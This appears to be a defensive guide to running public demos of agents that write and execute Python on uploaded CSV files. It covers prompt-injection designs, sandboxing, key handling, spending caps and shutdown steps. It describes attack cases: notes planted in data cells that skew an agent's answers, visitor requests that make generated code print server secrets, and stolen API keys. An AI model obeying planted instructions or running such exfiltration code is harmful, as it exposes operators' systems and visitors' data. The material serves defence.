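In 2023, Willison proposed splitting an agent into two models. A privileged model plans the work and can use tools, but never reads untrusted text. A quarantined model reads that text but has no tools. Its output must either fit a strict format, such as a number or one of a few categories, or go into a variable that the privileged model can pass along without seeing its contents.

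Suppose the visitor asks how much revenue came from sales with late invoices. The quarantined model reads each note and outputs yes or no, and ordinary code adds up the rows marked yes. In the five-row sales file, only South's note mentions a late invoice, so the correct total is 950. The attacker's note in the East row might cause the model to output yes wrongly, which would raise the total to 2,380. The note couldn't start a program or open a file.

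If the model handles each row separately, a malicious note can affect only its own row, but a table of 50,000 rows may take 50,000 model calls. Sending many notes in each call costs less but lets one note influence the answers for the others.

Open-ended questions such as "What do customers complain about?" are harder because they need answers in sentences, and a simple format check can't distinguish an accurate summary from one the attacker dictated. The software can show the summary to the visitor without letting the privileged model read it. The summary then can't harm the operator's server, but it may still mislead the visitor.

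**Code-then-execute.** Here the model writes a complete program before anything reads the data. The program can call a quarantined model when it needs to interpret text. For the question about late invoices, it might be:

```python
late = df["notes"].map(
    lambda note: ask_yes_no("Does this mention a late invoice?", note)
)
print(df.loc[late, "revenue"].sum())
```

The function `ask_yes_no` calls a model without tools and accepts only "yes" or "no" as an answer. The notes can change which rows count, but the program stays the same.

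Of the three designs, this one fits the task best because a data-analysis agent already writes code. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues apply it to an agent that queries databases and analyzes the results in Python. The agent can still retrieve data and draw charts, but it can no longer look at the results and decide whether they answer the question.

A model that can't read the cells is less useful in a CSV demo. If the region column contains "North", "north" and "Nth", for example, the model may report three regions instead of one. It also can't see full error messages, but the framework could return the error type and line number, which are often enough to fix a simple mistake.

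The web page could also keep column names from the model by asking the visitor which column holds revenue and which holds regions. That adds perhaps a minute of work, which is tolerable with six columns but annoying with eighty. The page could then show the different spellings of each region and let the visitor merge them, since the model can't read them.

None of this stops a planted file path from doing harm when the agent passes it as an argument, so the demo still needs a save function that ignores any folders in the path.

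### What a malicious visitor can still do

A malicious visitor can ask a code-then-execute agent for a program that prints the server's environment variables. The program doesn't need to read the CSV file, so hiding the cells from the model doesn't prevent this attack. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues state that plan-then-execute doesn't prevent injections in the user's own prompt.

Another of their designs, context minimisation, does address that prompt. The software deletes the visitor's question once the model has turned it into a query, so the question can't control the wording of the final answer. This would help a shop whose customers try to talk its chatbot into a discount. In a demo that runs code, however, the harmful program would already have run before the model wrote its answer.

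The model may refuse malicious requests. Anthropic tested the model behind Fable 5.1, without its production safeguards, on 61 malicious coding requests, such as writing malware. It made each request ten times, and the model refused 90.3% of the time. In the same test, the model completed 98.4% of the permitted requests, which included running network-mapping tools that, in a demo, would map the operator's network.

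Operators who let an agent run free-form Python, instead of giving it a fixed set of tools, have to limit what that code can reach. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues add a sandbox to their database agent for this reason. They judge that the sandbox doesn't make the agent less useful, but note that code can still explore the sandbox and reveal any data there through its output.

### Adding these defences to a sandbox

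The earlier defences are still worth having with a good sandbox, partly because they protect things the sandbox doesn't. For example, if the model never reads a planted note about capping large sales, the honest visitor gets the right total.

Screening and model training also stop much of the casual abuse. Someone who pastes in a well-known attack out of curiosity will probably fail and may not bother to write a better one. Determined attackers are harder to stop. In Anthropic's stronger coding test, the probes cut the share of successful attempts from 57% to 13%, but the number of scenarios broken at least once fell only from 38 to 36. The attacker failed more often but still succeeded at least once in nearly every scenario.

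Those failures are useful if they produce alerts. An operator who sees several rejected requests from one visitor can look at the session before an attempt succeeds, but gets no warning if the model silently ignores an attack. A second check helps most when it fails for different reasons from the first. Two checks that each miss 10% of attacks would together miss 1% if their errors were independent, but two language models may well be fooled by the same sentence.

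For a small CSV demo, code-then-execute inside a sandbox is a sensible default, with a quarantined model only for questions that need the text. Each question can start with a fresh context, which also helps with a problem Wang and colleagues describe, where security rules lose influence as intermediate results accumulate. When a reviewer flags a program, the operator can keep that session's question, code and uploaded file for investigation, as long as the demo's privacy notice tells visitors this may happen. The operator can delete everyone else's files as usual.

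## Limiting who can use a demo and what it can spend

Sandboxes and safer agent designs protect a demo where strangers can type any question and upload any file. An operator can also restrict what visitors can ask and upload, and limit how much money an attacker can spend.

### Seven ways to show an agent

| Form of demo | What it removes | What it costs | New risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recording | Both attackers | Nobody can try the agent | Viewers see only the successes the team chose |
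| Fixed sample files | The outsider's planted file | Visitors can't analyze their own data | A sample from a public dataset may itself contain an attack |
| Preset questions | The malicious visitor's typed requests | Visitors can't ask what they want to know | The server may accept questions that aren't on the page |
| Sign-in or invitation | Anonymous visitors | Fewer people try it, and someone has to manage accounts | Access codes spread, and account details can leak |
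| Visitor's own API key | Theft of the operator's key | Visitors need an account with a model provider | Attackers can steal visitors' keys |
| Download to run locally | Both attackers' route to the operator's server | Installation takes time and skill | A planted file can run code on the visitor's computer |
| Open upload | Neither attacker | The operator pays for everyone | All the risks of a public code-running demo |

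Fixed files and preset questions work best together. If visitors can upload a file, a note planted in it may influence the agent even when the only available question is total revenue by region. If they can type their own questions, they can ask for the server's environment variables, whichever file is used. With five files and ten questions, the operator can run the agent once for each of the 50 combinations, check and store the answers, and show them to visitors without running any more code. Visitors then can't see how much the answers vary between runs.

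Visitors can edit the requests their browser sends, so a menu on the web page is not enough by itself. GitLab's *CVE-2024-1728* (2024) describes a flaw in Gradio that let users alter these requests to read files on the machine behind a public app. The page should therefore send only a question's number, and the server should look up the wording.

Signing in gives the operator someone to contact or ban. It doesn't stop an attack through a file planted by an outsider, because an honest account holder uploads the file. How well sign-in works also depends on easily overlooked details. snap-stanford's *Biomni*, the instructions for a biomedical research agent from Stanford University, warns that the agent runs model-written code "with full system privileges" and should be isolated in production. The agent's built-in web page accepts connections from other machines by default. An operator can require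 an access code, but the instructions include the default code, so anyone who has read them can get in unless the operator chooses a new one.

Charles University in Prague offers its researchers the same agent under tighter rules. According to the university's *Biomni Web on Chimera*, each user needs an account on its computing cluster and works in a separate session with their own Anthropic or OpenAI key. The university protects its budget by not supplying a shared key. It also makes users personally responsible for whatever the agent does, but a researcher who unknowingly uploads a poisoned dataset may be unable to tell what they have become responsible for. Sessions keep running after the user closes the browser, which would give a planted background program more time to run.

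### Who should pay for the model?

If visitors bring their own API keys, an attacker can't run up the operator's model bill. But the server is still as open to attack as before, and it now handles many people's keys.

Streamlit's *Chat with pandas DataFrames using LLMs* (2023) is a tutorial for an app where visitors upload a table and enter their OpenAI key. It warns that the app's LangChain tool "is vulnerable to arbitrary code execution" and urges caution in sharing the app, then explains how to put it on Streamlit's public hosting service. The program that receives the keys also runs the Python code that the model writes. A malicious visitor who took over such an app could collect the keys of everyone who used it afterwards. Liu and colleagues demonstrated this attack on their own copy of a real app.

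Asking visitors for keys can therefore increase the total harm. An operator with one key limited to $10 a day can lose at most that much daily, while a hundred visitors with unlimited keys could together lose far more. Visitors who have to supply a key should create one just for the demo, give it a low spending limit and cancel it when they finish.

ui-insight's *Data Crawler Carl*, a tool for exploring CSV files, lets a workshop leader share a link that fills in the API key for participants, so they don't have to register with a model provider. The leader should assume that someone will forward the link, and cancel the key at the end of the day.

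### Moving the risk to the visitor

When people run an agent on their own computers, a malicious request harms only the person who types it. But a planted file is more dangerous than it would be in a public demo, because the agent's code may be able to open anything the user can, including files they would never have uploaded.

Projects usually leave these limits to the user. Dibia's *LIDA* (2023), a library that makes charts by running model-written code, tells users to run it in a secure environment "with appropriate permissions" but doesn't say what those permissions are. People who use the library to avoid writing Python are unlikely to know which permissions to set.

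Microsoft's *Data Formulator* links to an open online demo of its data agent and gives instructions for installing the agent directly or in a Docker container. The agent runs its code in a sandbox, and an earlier version of the instructions lists authentication, code signing and rate limiting as Microsoft's other security work. A large company can maintain an online service and several ways of installing it, but a small team that publishes only one local version should publish the container, so that inexperienced users are protected by default.

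Local installation can also exclude many of the people a demo is for. Biomni downloads about 11 GB of data by default and also needs a software environment described as "massive" in its instructions. A biologist who wants to try one question may well give up before finishing the installation.

An intermediate option on Hugging Face is for visitors to duplicate a public Space. The *Hub Python Library documentation* recommends this for people who want control over the app's settings. The copy uses the visitor's own key and hardware, and no other visitor needs access to it. But the visitor becomes the copy's operator and has to apply any later security fixes.

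### Leaving code execution out

No project appears to have said publicly that it closed a live demo because the agent ran code, though some may have done so without explaining why. The closest published reason is in *Chat with Your CSV*, a tutorial from Research Computing at Arizona State University, which explains why its app avoids running code the model writes. Instead, ordinary pandas code calculates a summary of the table, and a model answers questions from that summary. The tutorial says this "keeps a hackathon demo safe and predictable".

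The drawback is that the model can use only what the summary contains. The shop owner who wants to know which region grew fastest will get a reliable answer only if the programmer included revenue by region and quarter.

Data Crawler Carl allows a wider range of questions. The model writes database queries, which run in the visitor's browser, and chooses among seven types of chart that the page can draw. The page removes HTML tags from the model's text before using it, and the full dataset never leaves the visitor's computer. Either design would suit someone who wants to help people explore a table, but not researchers whose paper is about an agent that writes and runs Python, because visitors wouldn't be trying that agent.

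### Settings that make a demo more public than intended

Setting `share=True` in Gradio puts an app on the internet. Gradio's *Share Links and Share Servers* explains that the resulting web address leads through a tunnel to the developer's own machine, where the code keeps running. Sharing a code-running agent this way may give strangers access to that machine and any research data on it.

Anyone who has the link can use the app. Hugging Face's *LLM Course documentation* says the link lasts up to 72 hours and that Gradio creates one automatically in Google Colab, a service for running Python notebooks. Gradio's *Security and File Access* warns that sharing an app by any method exposes certain files on the host machine. In its 2024 audit, Trail of Bits also found a flaw in the tunnel that could have let an attacker redirect visitors' traffic and steal their uploads and chatbot conversations.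 A share link is reasonable for showing an image classifier to a colleague, but an agent that runs code needs a sandbox before anyone else gets the link.

In Hugging Face Spaces, the usual mistake is to store a key as a "variable" instead of a "secret". A developer called pradhann reported on the company's forum that someone was using their OpenAI key, even though they had already replaced it. The reply explained that variables are public and anyone who duplicates the Space can reuse them, whereas secrets stay private. If pradhann had stored the new key as a variable as well, it would have been public too.

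Hugging Face's *Secrets Scanning* says that people most often expose credentials by writing them directly into their code. In *OpenAI KEY is public*, Jofthomas alerted another user to such a key and suggested making the Space private or storing the key as a secret. Hugging Face scans every code upload for hard-coded keys, but the scan can't detect when an agent's own code later prints a correctly stored secret on a visitor's screen.

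A host may also take a demo offline. In *Space "Bitguy07/browser-automation-studio" incorrectly flagged as abusive*, Bitguy07 complained that Hugging Face paused a browser-controlling agent after every successful build, although only its developer used it. In another forum thread, *Cannot restart my private space*, one member guesses that automatic scanners may react to web pages that offer a command line or a coding agent, because these resemble tools for controlling a machine remotely. A team that plans to show an agent at a conference should have a recording ready in case the host takes the live version offline.

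### Working out a daily spending limit

An operator can calculate the most that a demo could lose in a day before opening it:

maximum loss = sessions × calls per session × (price per call + computing cost per call)

Suppose the demo allows 200 sessions a day and ten model calls per session. Each call costs at most $0.02 and leads to at most 30 seconds of computing, which adds $0.001 on a machine that costs $0.12 an hour. The demo can then spend at most 200 × 10 × $0.021, or $42 a day. These inputs are illustrative, and an operator should replace them with their own.

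The price per call has to be based on the largest call the app permits, which here is 15,000 input tokens at $1 per million and 1,000 output tokens at $5 per million. A typical first call would give too low a figure, because the framework resends the earlier code and results at each step. If the first call contains 3,000 tokens and each later call adds 1,000, ten calls contain 75,000 tokens, 2.5 times the 30,000 in ten calls the size of the first.

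The $42 is a true maximum only if the limits hold. The next table compares it with two ways in which they could fail, with and without a hard cap of $10 a day on the key:

| What happens | Model calls attempted | Loss without a cap | Loss with a $10 cap |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Visitors use every permitted session | 2,000 | $42 | $10.50 |
| The demo limits each address to five sessions but has no overall limit, and an attacker uses 1,000 addresses | 50,000 | $1,050 | $10.50 |
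| An attacker steals the key and makes 200,000 calls elsewhere | 200,000 | $4,000 | $10 |

The extra 50 cents pays for computing during the 500 calls that the cap allows. The second row applies if the host adds machines as demand rises. On a single rented server, the computing bill would stay the same, but the demo would become very slow.

The stolen key is the most expensive case because none of the demo's limits apply to it. The 200,000 calls are close to the number in the two-minute case Shivam describes. The $4,000 estimate may be too low, since a thief can send much longer prompts than the app permits, or use a more expensive model if the key allows it.

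A hard cap makes the provider refuse calls once the demo reaches its spending limit. Some budget settings only send an email, which would be useless against an attack that lasts two minutes. Prepaying is a simple alternative, as long as the operator turns off automatic top-ups. The operator should also give the demo its own key, so that reaching the limit doesn't interrupt the team's other work.

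Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Open AI Co-Scientist*, an agent that proposes research hypotheses, keeps its public demo cheap by using only free models. The laboratory asks people with larger projects to run their own copy with their own API key. The agent isn't described as running code, but the same arrangement would work for a demo that does, if the free models are good enough to show what the agent can do.

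Cutting the number of steps also saves money. *Data Analyst (ReAct Code Agent)*, a Hugging Face demo by dkondic, answers questions about an uploaded CSV but stops after two steps "in order to limit inference costs". With two calls per session instead of ten, the maximum cost in the example falls from $42 to $8.40. This lowers the quality of the answers, because an agent with two steps has little chance to correct code that fails.

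An agent's own cost estimates cannot replace a spending cap. SourcePulse's *codescientist by allenai*, a summary of a research agent from the Allen Institute for AI, describes the agent's cost estimates as approximate and tells users to monitor their keys and set hard limits.

A cap creates a new way to attack the demo, because anyone who uses up the day's $10 shuts out everyone else. In the example, that takes 50 full sessions. Allowing each signed-in account only three sessions would limit one person to 30 calls, or 6% of the day's allowance. Limits per internet address work less well, because an attacker can rent many addresses and a whole university may share one.

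### Patching, watching and closing the demo

Operators need to update the software that runs the demo's web page, as well as the agent and its sandbox. GCVE's *CVE-2025-48889* describes a flaw in Gradio before version 5.31.0 that let attackers copy files on the server without logging in. Hugging Face displays a notice when a Space uses an old version of Gradio, as it does for *Data Analyst Agent*, but somebody still has to change the version and check that the app works.

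Sometimes no fix is available to install. On 18 December 2025, Zero Day Initiative's *(0Day) Hugging Face smolagents Remote Python Executor Deserialization of Untrusted Data* (2025) disclosed a flaw in the part of smolagents that sends code elsewhere to run. An attacker could exploit it without logging in. Zero Day Initiative had submitted its report only nine days earlier, and it uses the "0Day" label for flaws it publishes before a fix is available. Until the fix arrives, an operator has to turn off the affected feature or close the demo.

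Useful logs record the time, the account, the question, the generated code, the number of model calls and any attempt to exceed a limit. The Livermore project writes each run to a file with the time in its name. The web app should send its logs to storage that the sandbox can't reach, or an intruder could delete them.

Someone also has to respond to alerts. After the July 2026 intrusion, which took place over a weekend, Hugging Face changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a staff member within minutes, any day of the week. A student or small laboratory can't match that, but they can open the demo only during working hours or have it shut itself down after a set number of rejected requests. They should also put an email address for security reports on the page and have more than one person check it.

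An expiry date keeps a demo from staying online after its builders have stopped looking after it. A conference demo might close two weeks after the last session, with its API key set to expire the same day. If people are still using the demo, the team can extend the date, but someone then has to decide to keep maintaining it.

Operators should write down the shutdown procedure before they need it, since they may have to follow it at night with an attack in progress:

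1. Cancel the model key at the provider, because a stolen copy works even when the demo is offline.
2. Block visitors and outgoing connections, but leave the server's disk intact.
3. Copy the logs and any suspicious files to another machine. On a Space, do this before restarting, which may delete them.
4. Replace every other password or token that the server could read.
5. Tell visitors which files or keys an attacker may have seen, and when.
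6. Rebuild from a clean copy, or delete the server with its stored uploads and cloud permissions.

For a planned closure with no sign of an attack, cancelling the key and deleting the server and its data are usually enough. A recording can then replace the live page so that links in the paper still work.

### Should researchers open their demos?

The best argument for an open demo is that outsiders can test what a team claims. Authors choose the examples in a paper or a video, and an agent that handles their clean sales table may fail on one with misspelled regions and missing months. People who can upload their own data will find such failures quickly. They don't need programming skills or a powerful computer, so the shop owners and biologists the team built the agent for can test it too. *Data Analyst Agent* also shows the code behind each answer, and describes this transparency as "deliberate".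 Visitors who read Python can check the calculation.

Open demos also help researchers find security flaws. Liu and colleagues found live apps running as root, which they could not have learned from a framework's source code. Some developers fixed their apps quickly after learning of the flaws.

The best argument for closing a demo is that a research team may be unable to defend a public service. Its members have other work, they may all leave when the grant ends, and an attacker needs to succeed only once. Visitors share the risk but can't judge it, because they can't see from the page whether the code runs in a sandbox or whether anyone is reading the logs. A team that closes its demo can still publish its code, its test questions and the agent's complete answers. Skilled outsiders can then look for flaws on their own machines, as Liu, Zhang and colleagues did with open-source agents.

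Much of the disagreement is about what outsiders need to check. They need the code and the test data to verify a reported accuracy score, and a live demo adds little. But many of them need somewhere to upload their own messy tables to find out whether the agent can handle them. Published code is little use to people who can't install it. Publishing the code also makes a live demo somewhat easier to attack.

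A team has the strongest reason to close its demo when nobody has time to maintain a sandbox or respond to a report. In that case, it should publish its code and stored answers to sample questions, and not accept uploads. A team that can maintain a sandbox has good reason to accept uploads for a few weeks after its paper appears, when the most people will want to test its claims. It should require sign-in and set a hard spending cap on its API key.
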